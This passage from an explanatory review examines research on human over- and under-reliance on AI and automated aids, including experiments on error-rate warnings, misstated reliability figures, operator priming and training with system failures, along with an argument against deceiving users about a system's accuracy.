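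A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their views on AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern remained after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

This apparent support for lowering trust may only show that the sceptics judged the AI more accurately, since four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. A participant who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted them all. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite earlier work suggesting that an aid may do more harm than good once its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. At 43%, this AI was well below that range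 and deserved scepticism.

With this mix of correct and incorrect suggestions, scepticism raises accuracy if the rate of accepted errors falls by more than three-quarters as much as the rate of rejected correct suggestions rises. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the fall would have had to be more than nine times the rise. The threshold depends on the AI's accuracy, as in the break-even calculation for doctors. The researchers also measured attitudes instead of changing them, so the sceptics may have differed from the enthusiasts in other ways that made them better at the task.

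Beck and colleagues also varied the first impression by showing some participants three correct suggestions at the start and others three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the remaining seven suggestions. The researchers suggest that people may have arrived with beliefs too firm for three examples to change, or may have judged each suggestion afresh. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no clear effect.

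### Signs of too little trust

People often believe that an imperfect aid is worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues review several such findings and mention one explanation, that people expect machines to be flawless and so count each error heavily against them. In a simulated warehouse task, Barg-Walkow and Rogers used automation that was right 75% of the time, but told different groups that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The groups told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability. The group told 90% estimated it more accurately, even though that figure was exaggerated.

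Zhang and colleagues' own experiment illustrates how a study can understate over-reliance. They asked 36 students to classify shapes with the help of aids, one of which was right 82% of the time. They then excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time when this aid gave them a wrong answer on difficult shapes, reasoning that they weren't engaging with the task. But these four may equally have been the clearest cases of automation bias in the sample.

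Professionals also discount good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists judged cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The paper attributes this partly to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight, which it calls automation neglect.

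Hospital records are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. They agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases it called clear but only 84% of those it flagged. In the first year, they rejected 30% of its flags.

Even a radiologist who never made mistakes would reject the AI's flags more often than its negative results. Suppose that 10% of patients have an embolism, and that the AI flags 90% of their scans and 5% of clear scans. In 1,000 scans, it would flag 90 with embolisms and 45 without, so this radiologist would agree with 67% of its flags and about 99% of its negative results. The rejection rates therefore can't show that radiologists trusted the AI too little unless we also know how often the rejected flags were right. Rejections became less common after the first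 year, which the researchers say could reflect learning or automation bias.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have names for both tendencies. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and others, which found that people became less willing to use algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than humans overall. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and others reported algorithm appreciation, a willingness to give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's.

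Researchers often measure willingness to take advice as the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who first says 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compares results from several studies. People typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3. Logg and her colleagues found about 0.45 for algorithms, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI found about 0.54.

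People can give an algorithm more weight than they give a person and still give it too little. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

*w* = *σ*ₕ² / (*σ*ₕ² + *σ*ₐ²),

where *σ*ₕ is the typical size of the person's error and *σ*ₐ that of the advice. The two deserve equal weight only when they are equally accurate. An algorithm whose errors are half as large as the person's deserves a weight of 0.8, while one whose errors are twice as large deserves 0.2. A weight of 0.45 is too low in the first case and too high in the second, so algorithm appreciation is compatible with undertrust.

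Aversion and appreciation are also compatible. Logg compares algorithms with human advisers, while Dietvorst compares people who have seen an algorithm err with people who haven't. Someone might at first prefer the algorithm to a human adviser, then abandon it after its first visible mistake.

### Both errors in one session

The same person can rely on a system too much and too little within an hour, because a general level of trust doesn't tell them which outputs are wrong. When Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate tumour content, the experts changed a correct estimate to agree with a wrong AI 38 times. The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 assisted estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right and no such error was possible, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert began right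 and the AI was wrong.

Yet Rosbach and colleagues observe that the same experts seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was correct. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. By the formula above, 0.44 would be about right for an AI whose typical error was 13% larger than the experts'.

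However, no single weight was right for all of this AI's advice, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. Experts who could tell good advice from bad should have followed the good advice closely and mostly ignored the bad. The experts did give poor advice less weight, but they still moved toward it. A warning to trust the AI less would have reduced this movement, but it would also have led them to neglect more of the accurate advice.

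The AI also made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. This is compatible with the excess of harmful switches because an estimate can move much closer to the truth without counting as a switch. The researchers counted a switch only when an estimate crossed 25%, the tumour content that one kind of DNA test requires. Some switches may also have been ordinary variation, since the assisted round came two weeks after the first and no group repeated the task without AI.

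More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, or 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups. Experts who were more confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less. This analysis didn't separate good advice from bad, so experience may have protected against the AI's errors, or it may have made experts more dismissive of all its suggestions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found conflicting results across studies on whether people with expertise in a field show automation bias, even when the AI played a similar role.

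The annotation experiment helps explain why the two errors occur together. Participants caught 82% of suggestions with a misspelt or invented figure and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% when finding the error required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. On another table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion, because recognising that it was correct required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating emissions. If each of these low percentages comes from a single table that everyone saw, at least 48% of participants both accepted a wrong suggestion and rejected a right one because they lacked the same sort of knowledge. Less trust might have helped them with the first table but would have given them another reason to reject the correct suggestion on the second.

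Knowing a system's overall reliability may not help people much. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an aid's reliability changed over time. How well people adjusted their trust and reliability estimates did not significantly predict their performance or their ability to spot the aid's failures.

The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues also made a mistake unrelated to their general level of trust. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both drew on some of the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds, and a shadow on the image makes disease four times as likely, raising the probability to 80%. If the AI flags the case because of the same shadow, the probability should stay at 80%. A radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence of equal strength will multiply the odds by four again and reach 94%. Radiologists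 can therefore be too easily reassured when the AI agrees and too dismissive when it disagrees. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI suggestions and sometimes discount valid findings.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Someone must still decide how to assign each case, but they can use records of how well radiologists and the AI perform on each kind of case, rather than relying on how much a radiologist trusts the AI while reading a scan.

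## Do people decide better after being told that a system makes errors?

Warnings that a system makes errors have led people to accept less of its wrong advice in some experiments and made no clear difference in others. It is harder to judge how much good advice the warnings lead people to reject, mainly because the experiments with the best measurements used a task that people could do almost perfectly without help. The warnings in all of these experiments came before people started work, unlike disclaimers inside chatbot answers or failures that people experience in training.

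### Stating the error rate

The most detailed evidence comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In its three experiments, participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. They looked at images of tissue containing dark and light cells, and classified each sample as positive or negative according to which colour was in the majority. For the first 60 samples, a label above the image showed a simulated AI's recommendation. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten with one particular mix of colours, so the AI was biased. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

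The first experiment divided 175 students into three groups. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%, so both figures slightly overstated it. In the second experiment, 198 online participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible", can be biased and can give wrong recommendations. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help.

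The table shows how often participants misclassified three sets of samples: those the AI got wrong; those with the mirror-image mix of colours, which the AI got right; and more samples of the first kind, classified after the AI was off. The last column gives the participants' estimate of how often the AI was wrong. In the second and third experiments, only people who had noticed errors gave an estimate.

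| Experiment and message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Errors after the AI was off | Estimated AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% | 27% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% | 35% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 5% | 19% | 22% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% | 21% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% | 20% |
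| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% | 19% |
| 3: warning, never had AI | 4% | 13% | 6% | – |

Students who read "20% wrong" accepted fewer than half as many wrong labels as students who read nothing. But the difference between these two groups was statistically clear only over the last five of the ten wrong labels, and no other comparison between two groups was statistically clear. By then the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more, while the warned students remained about as cautious as at the start.

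Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. Their results don't establish this, because the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was well within what chance could produce. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval from about 5 percentage points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 in favour of "20% wrong". The earlier studies they review also have mixed results. Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that the two wordings affected how people used a diagnostic aid. Kim and Song found that people trusted an AI less, and accepted less of its advice, when they were told either figure than when they were told neither, but the wording made no difference.

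The students' beliefs about the AI don't explain who followed it. All three groups overestimated the AI's error rate, so by this measure they all trusted it too little. The uninformed group's estimate was the most accurate, yet that group accepted the most wrong labels. This may partly be a measurement artifact, since someone who accepts a wrong label probably doesn't count it as an error and so gives a lower estimate. Even so, people who believed the AI was wrong more than a fifth of the time did not act on that belief when shown a wrong label.

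### A general warning

In the second experiment, the general warning cut the acceptance of wrong labels from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the same warning cut it only from 35% to 32%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The two results are compatible because both are imprecise. Their average, with more weight on the more precise result, is a reduction of about nine percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly one to sixteen. The warning probably helps, but by less than the second experiment alone suggests.

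The warning also removed little of the harm that the AI caused. In the third experiment, people who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. The AI's advice raised this to 35%, and the warning lowered it by three percentage points.

Some of the harm persisted after the AI was turned off. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning protected people from acquiring the AI's bias, because the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI and the warned group didn't. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, and that is the comparison that tests the warning's effect. Lasting protection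 is therefore plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

There is little evidence that the warning worked by lowering trust. In the third experiment, warned and unwarned users of the AI rated their trust in healthcare AI at 6.2 and 6.3 on a nine-point scale, and gave almost the same estimates of the AI's error rate. In the second experiment, the two groups' estimates of the error rate didn't differ significantly, but 93% of the warned participants reported noticing errors, against 82% of the others. The warning may have reminded people to compare the label with the image without changing their opinion of the AI. Trust still mattered to some degree, since in all three experiments people who accepted more wrong labels also reported more trust in healthcare AI afterwards, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.42.

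The errors were also unevenly spread among students. Uninformed students in the first experiment accepted 29% of wrong labels on average, but their individual rates had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. If every student had had the same 29% chance of accepting each wrong label, it would have been about 14. A minority probably accepted most of their wrong labels and many others accepted few or none, so a warning to everyone reached many people who didn't need it.

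### Why these experiments could hardly detect a cost

In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned participants made almost the same number of errors on samples where the AI was right. But rejecting correct advice causes an error only if the person's own answer is wrong. In earlier work with the same task, people working alone misclassified at most 6% of samples of any kind, so even someone who ignored every label would have made few errors.

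The third experiment gives slightly better evidence of how much a warning reduces the benefit of correct advice. Its participants found one mix of colours harder than expected, and those without the AI got 13% of these samples wrong. Correct labels from the AI cut this to 3% for unwarned users and 5% for warned ones, so warned users still got about eight of the ten percentage points of improvement. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

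Over all 60 samples, people without the AI made errors on about 3%, and people with it made errors on just over 6%, whether or not they had read the warning. Always following the AI would have produced errors on 17%. People would have done best to ignore it, and when that is so, almost anything that makes them more cautious will look beneficial. The effect of added caution could be very different with an aid that is more accurate than its users, such as the 93% accurate one that people judging coloured dots already used too little.

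Vicente and Matute acknowledge that the task was easy but defend studying it, arguing that organisations sometimes introduce AI to save time or staff costs, or to counter fatigue, and not because it makes better decisions than people. The defence is reasonable for those uses, but the experiments still aren't informative about accurate aids.

### Describing a system as worse than it is

*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, the warehouse study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers mentioned earlier, tested a much larger exaggeration than rounding a 17% error rate up to 20%. In experiments lasting two and four days, people worked on two tasks at once, and some of them read that the aid was right only 60% of the time, when it was actually right 75% of the time.

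These people believed the false figure at the start and still underestimated the aid when each experiment ended. This is the clearest case here of people being deliberately led to trust an aid too little, yet it hardly affected their behaviour. There were few differences in how the groups used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or rose as people gained experience. Believing the false figure therefore led to little extra checking of wrong advice and little neglect of right advice.

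Introductions had a much stronger effect on behaviour in an experiment on automated driving. Forty people took a 17-minute highway drive in a car that drove itself but could require them to take over. Some first received information designed to promote trust in the system, and others information designed to lower it. Reported trust differed between the groups by a medium-sized amount. At one point, drivers had to take over to avoid a collision. Those in the trust-promoting group took 1.15 seconds longer on average to do so, and six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. The trust-promoting group had also looked less at the road and the instruments, and more at an unrelated task.

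The experiment compared only these two introductions, so the cautious one may have helped, the favourable one may have done harm, or both. It is also unclear what drawbacks lower trust had when the car could handle the situation. In two other situations, where taking over was optional, the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 to 5 times higher among drivers in the trust-promoting group, according to the published summary. Read literally, this means that lower trust led to fewer unnecessary takeovers, but it fits so poorly with the other results that the wording may be a mistake.

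### Priming operators of unmanned vehicles

Another experiment compared favourable and unfavourable introductions with no introduction. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, had 48 people each supervise four simulated vehicles searching for targets. An automated scheduler assigned the vehicles' tasks. Its plans were good but not the best possible, so intervening could help. Participants covered 63% of the search area on average, compared with 56% in a mission where the operator went along with the scheduler.

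After training, a third of the participants read six favourable comments by earlier users of the system, a third read six unfavourable ones, and a third read none. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) quotes one of the unfavourable comments: "I did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler." Clare's computer model of the operators predicted that the unfavourable comments would lower their trust and make them intervene more, raising the area covered by 9% compared with no comments.

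Neither part of the prediction held for the participants as a whole. Favourable comments raised trust by about 14% compared with no comments, but unfavourable ones did not reduce it significantly. The three groups covered similar areas.

They did differ in how often they attacked the wrong target, meaning a friendly one or a hostile one that the rules did not yet allow them to attack. Operators who had read unfavourable comments destroyed such a target in 11 of their 32 missions, compared with 3 of 64 for the other operators. Each operator flew two missions, so as few as six people could account for the 11.

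Clare thinks these operators most likely had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood an instruction. At two of five points during the mission, they took 61% and 46% longer to respond to a message than operators who had read favourable comments. At the other three, the groups didn't differ significantly. If he is right, distrust can cause errors in parts of the job where the automation gives no advice. An experiment that counted only wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected would not have recorded these errors.

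A later article on the work, *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, gives more prominence to a benefit for frequent computer game players, who tended to trust the scheduler too much. Gamers primed toward lower trust performed 10% better than those primed toward higher trust. The article describes the lower level as more appropriate, so the unfavourable comments may have corrected gamers' overtrust instead of making them trust the scheduler too little.

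This is some evidence for directing warnings at people who are likely to trust too much. But the 10% is the difference between two primed groups, and part of it may have arisen because favourable comments made gamers perform worse. None of the five hypotheses that Clare derived from his model concerned gamers, so the finding also needs a study designed to test it. Neither the article's abstract nor The Psychologist's account mentions the mistaken attacks.

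Clare also tried to lower trust with a chart that, throughout the mission, compared the area covered so far with what earlier users had supposedly achieved. Some participants saw a demanding comparison and others an easy one. He expected those who fell short of the demanding target to trust the scheduler less and intervene more. Instead, they reported 30% less confidence in their own performance, with no significant difference in trust or in the area covered. People who are told that results are poor may blame themselves or the situation as readily as the automation.

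### Experts, and an aid that was always right

There is less evidence about warning professionals. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, examined whether priming radiologists' attitudes affected how they handled correct and incorrect AI suggestions on mammograms. A Veterinary View Box newsletter item, *How do AI recommendations affect radiologist interpretation*, reports 92 participants across two studies, one of which concerned explanations rather than attitudes. Vicente and Matute cite this work as evidence that promoting negative attitudes has not consistently stopped people from accepting wrong advice. They also cite an experiment by Vered and others (2023) in which people who had learned about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error still followed its incorrect recommendations.

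The clearest sign that lowered trust can do harm comes from a 2008 experiment by Rice and others, described by Clare. People saw either positive or negative images of automation, then identified objects with the help of an aid that was always right. Those who had seen the positive images were faster and more accurate. Because the aid never gave wrong advice, a less favourable attitude towards it could only make people do worse. In the tissue task, by contrast, people could safely ignore the AI.

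The table compares the main experiments on lowering trust. The scheduler has no single reliability figure because its plans varied in quality rather than being simply right or wrong.

| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | True reliability | Change in trust or belief | When the system was wrong | When the system was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 83% right | Estimates below the true reliability, as they also were without the message | Fewer wrong labels accepted, clearly so only in the second half | No visible cost, but little room for one |
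| Vicente and Matute, experiments 2 and 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 83% right | No clear change in estimates | Clear improvement in experiment 2, none in experiment 3 | No clear cost |
| Barg-Walkow and Rogers | The aid is right 60% of the time | 75% right | Fell below the true reliability and stayed there | Few differences in use | Few differences in use |
| Automated driving | Information designed to lower trust | Driver had to take over in one of three situations | Lower than after trust-promoting information | No collisions, against six | Reportedly fewer optional takeovers |
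| Clare | Six unfavourable comments | Good plans, but not the best possible | Not significantly lower than with no comments | No difference in area covered | More attacks on wrong targets, perhaps from overload |

Trust and behaviour often did not change together in these experiments. The false 60% figure changed beliefs but had little effect on use. In the tissue task, the general warning changed behaviour at least once, with no clear change in beliefs. An experimenter who measured only trust or only behaviour could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the message worked.

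### How long low expectations last

With experience, people corrected their estimates of an aid's accuracy faster when the figure they had been given was too high than when it was too low. The aid in the experiments by Barg-Walkow and Rogers was right 75% of the time. People who had read that it was right 90% of the time judged its accuracy correctly after the first day, while those who had read 60% were still underestimating it at the end of the fourth day.

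The false figure may not explain all of this difference, because people who had read the correct figure of 75% also underestimated the aid. If people generally judge an imperfect aid too harshly, an inflated figure could offset that tendency and bring their estimates close to the truth, while a low figure would make them underestimate the aid even more.

Simple statistics also favour the low figure's survival. Suppose an observer remembers every outcome and starts out thinking that the true figure and the stated one are equally likely. For an aid that is right with probability *r* when the stated figure is *s*, each outcome shifts the logarithm of the odds toward the truth by an average of

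*r* ln(*r*/*s*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*)).

With *r* at 0.75, each outcome shifts the log odds towards the true accuracy by an average of 0.092 when the stated figure is 90% and 0.050 when it is 60%. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the truth require a shift of about 3.0, which takes around 32 outcomes when the stated figure is 90% and 60 outcomes when it is 60%. The overstated figure takes fewer outcomes to correct because failures are strong evidence against a description that promises few of them, while successes are only weak evidence against a description of the aid as mediocre.

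The effect is stronger for very reliable systems. If a system is right 99.9% of the time and its users are told 99%, the same calculation gives about 445 outcomes. The calculation also assumes that users find out whether each output was right. In many jobs they find out only for the outputs they check, and a busy radiologist or clerk may need months of records to see the difference.

In Clare's experiment, the favourable comments no longer affected participants' questionnaire answers after two 20-minute missions. When asked how their trust had changed, 42% of operators said it fell over time and 17% said it rose. These operators could watch the scheduler make choices they disagreed with, which perhaps gave them more to learn from than a simple right or wrong answer would have. The Psychologist's account suggests that gamers took longer to unlearn their initial overconfidence.

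A warning can also affect behaviour for longer than it affects belief. In the first tissue experiment, a one-sentence warning kept students cautious through 60 samples, although their final estimates of the AI's accuracy were further from the truth than those of students who had not read it. The session was short, and nobody tested whether the warning would still work after a week of correct labels.

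### Is it acceptable to understate reliability?

Vicente and Matute recommend that warnings match a system's actual accuracy. They worry that a warning meant to reduce over-reliance could make people distrust an AI too much, even when it makes better decisions than people do. They cite a 2024 study by Gaba and others, in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. Such a warning can outweigh what people see of the model's performance.

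The main argument for understating a system's reliability is that accurate beliefs don't make people careful enough. The uninformed students in the tissue task support this premise, because they had the most accurate estimates but accepted the most wrong labels. If a false figure made such people check more, the deception might seem justified when a missed error could kill someone.

One objection to deliberately understating a system's accuracy is that it deprives users of information they need to make the decision. A doctor choosing between their own diagnosis and an AI's has to compare how likely each is to be right. If the hospital has secretly lowered the AI's accuracy figure, the doctor may reject advice they would have accepted had they known the true one, and then have to answer for the result. The patient, who also bears the consequences, didn't agree to the deception either. A false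 figure would also be hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight.

Understating a system's accuracy may also lead users to trust later systems too much. Users who discover that an organisation routinely describes 75% accurate aids as 60% accurate can adjust its figures upward, and they will then do the same for a new aid that really is right only 60% of the time. The policy works only while users don't know about it, and they could discover it by comparing the system's outputs with outcomes, which good oversight requires.

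The evidence that deceiving users helps is weak. In the experiment with the most clearly false figure, participants' trust stayed too low, but their use of the system changed little. The error-rate message that did reduce acceptance of wrong labels was close to the truth. The tasks were too different to compare honest and dishonest messages fairly, but anyone proposing to deceive users should have stronger evidence that it works.

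A message can mislead even if every statement in it is true. The unfavourable comments in Clare's experiment were real, but he took them only from people who disliked the scheduler, so they would have given readers a worse impression than a fair sample. Choosing "20% wrong" over "80% correct" is easier to defend, because readers can work out either figure from the other.

A truthful message can also be more useful than an overall error rate, for example by comparing the system with its users. Clare describes studies in which some participants read that an aid made about half as many errors as most participants, while others read that it made about 10 errors in 200 trials. Both statements can be true of the same aid, but only the first helps a person decide whose answer to prefer. In the tissue task, a fair comparison would have shown participants that most of them would do better alone.

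Another option is to tell people where the system fails. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong on every sample with one mix of colours and right on all the others, so "20% wrong" didn't describe its performance on either group. If participants had known which mix it got wrong, they could have judged those ten samples themselves and followed its labels on the other 50. People working alone misjudged 4% of those ten samples. At that rate, participants would have made errors on about 0.7% of all samples, compared with 3% for people without the AI and 6% for those who used it. This estimate assumes that they could recognise the mix reliably, and the experiments didn't test such a message. A developer would also have to know where its system fails, which takes more testing than estimating how often it fails.

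## Do people decide better after seeing a system fail?

People usually check a system more after they have seen it fail, but they mostly check the function that failed. An operator who has seen an alarm miss a fault will watch the instruments more closely, but may still accept the same system's diagnoses without checking them. Failures also lower trust more than successes raise it, which can be reasonable or excessive depending on what the person believed beforehand.

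### Failures during practice

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in Berlin with a simulation called AutoCAMS. Participants supervise a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally regulates oxygen, pressure and temperature automatically. When something breaks, an automated aid sounds an alarm and names the fault. Participants can check this diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. They also have to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appears at unpredictable times, so checking takes time away from these tasks.

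A diagnostic aid can miss a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or name the wrong fault, which can lead to a commission error. Bahner, Hueper and Manzey studied wrong diagnoses in an experiment with 24 people, published in 2008. Some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid more thoroughly afterward. But only 21% of all participants, or about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, too few to show whether the training prevented commission errors.

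Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested the effect of missed faults in practice, complementing the experiment with wrong diagnoses. They told all participants that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten practice faults, and an experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. For the other half, it caught and correctly diagnosed all ten. The comparison therefore measures the effect of experiencing misses beyond that of the warning alone.

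The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. At the first miss, 80% of people who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses during training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group had apparently learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had learned from training.

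Practice with misses did not make participants more careful about the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings relevant to checking them. By the time the aid named the wrong fault, every participant had worked through two faults it had missed, yet 74% still followed the wrong diagnosis, in almost equal proportions in the two groups.

The earlier training with wrong diagnoses had the opposite pattern. According to Bahner and colleagues, it made people check diagnoses more but not watch the instruments more while the alarm was silent. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, and both experiments were small, but together they suggest that people learn about each function separately.

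Another experiment with a simulated control task tested whether training still worked a week later. Its 45 participants practised for three and a half hours with an aid that never failed, one that misdiagnosed faults, or one that missed them. In the test, the aid failed in both ways. People who had practised with the aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid in the test gave a wrong diagnosis, so their training apparently did little to protect them against wrong diagnoses.

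The participants doubted only the function that had failed, which Lee and See would call high specificity. This is partly good news, although Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust does spread between functions, so the effect may depend on the system. The drawback is that instructors have to anticipate how a system will fail. Bahner and colleagues recommend that trainees experience failures of every automated function, which is feasible for an aid that sounds alarms and identifies faults but much harder for one with hundreds of uses.

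### Did the training produce undertrust?

The training with missed faults probably corrected overtrust. The aid missed 20% of faults in practice and 14% in the test, so trainees who judged it by their practice would have overestimated its failure rate only slightly. People who practised with a perfect aid had more reason to overtrust it, despite the warning. Bahner and colleagues measured behaviour, not trust, so this is an inference from what each group saw.

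The result could be very different for a more reliable system. If an alarm misses one fault in 1,000, a trainee will almost certainly never see a miss unless the instructor plants one. Two planted misses among ten faults would show the trainee a failure rate 200 times the true one. The instructor could also state the true rate, but trainees may well remember the demonstration better than the number.

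The extra vigilance also took effort. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when nothing was wrong, people who had seen the system miss faults in practice requested information about 19 times a minute, compared with about 14 for the others. If that difference of 4.6 held throughout the 100 minutes, each person who had seen misses made up to 460 extra clicks. Of the two faults the system missed, they overlooked about 0.7 fewer per person than the others did. The extra effort is worthwhile if a missed fault can suffocate the crew. Bahner and colleagues did not include the side tasks among their measures, so it is unknown whether the extra checking harmed the participants' other work.

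### One early failure

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested the effect of a single wrong diagnosis in a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier conference paper on the same students, reports that the researchers had told all of them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always cross-check it.

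Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail, 9 followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues conclude that direct experience of failures may effectively counter automation bias, but their breakdown of the errors makes this less certain.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
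|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit appeared in the short session. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasted. A longer run of success also didn't clearly make people more careless. Among students who had never seen a failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

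Students who had seen the early failure checked more throughout the long session. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, against 92.0% for the others, so the early failure cut the share of skipped readings by about two-thirds. Manzey and colleagues argue that this persistent checking reduced the chance of a commission error. But they measured this checking only in the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses, and those groups hardly differed in commission errors.

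Students who saw the aid fail early checked its diagnoses more carefully, but took no significantly longer to accept or reject them. The study did not report rejections of correct diagnoses as an outcome, so it can't rule out some under-reliance. However, for most diagnoses, a student could tell whether the aid was right by looking at two to four readings, and so had little reason to reject a correct diagnosis out of suspicion. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of an ambiguous shadow has no such conclusive check.

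### Looking without noticing

Some people check everything they should and still follow wrong advice. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. The researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked these five what they had seen. Four couldn't report it correctly. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the display had shown it to be much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it.

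Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They had suspected it after an earlier experiment with 56 students, in which 18 followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 of them after opening all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error had spent more time on each reading that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it had spent no longer than usual.

The finding complicates the case for lowering trust, because people can check more without thinking more carefully. A suspicious operator might open more displays out of habit or obedience and learn nothing from them. The finding is also a reason for caution about training programmes that judge success by clicks or eye movements alone. The early failure may have helped by making students take the readings seriously as well as open a few more, but the group that saw it made only two commission errors, too few to tell.

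### Why failures weigh more than successes

Trust falls faster than it rises. In an experiment by Lee and Moray published in 1992, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and rated their trust after every trial. Their trust rose gradually while a pump worked and dropped sharply both times it failed. In the spacecraft simulation, students who saw the early wrong diagnosis similarly needed about 20 correct ones to recover their trust, which never reached the level of students who had seen no failure.

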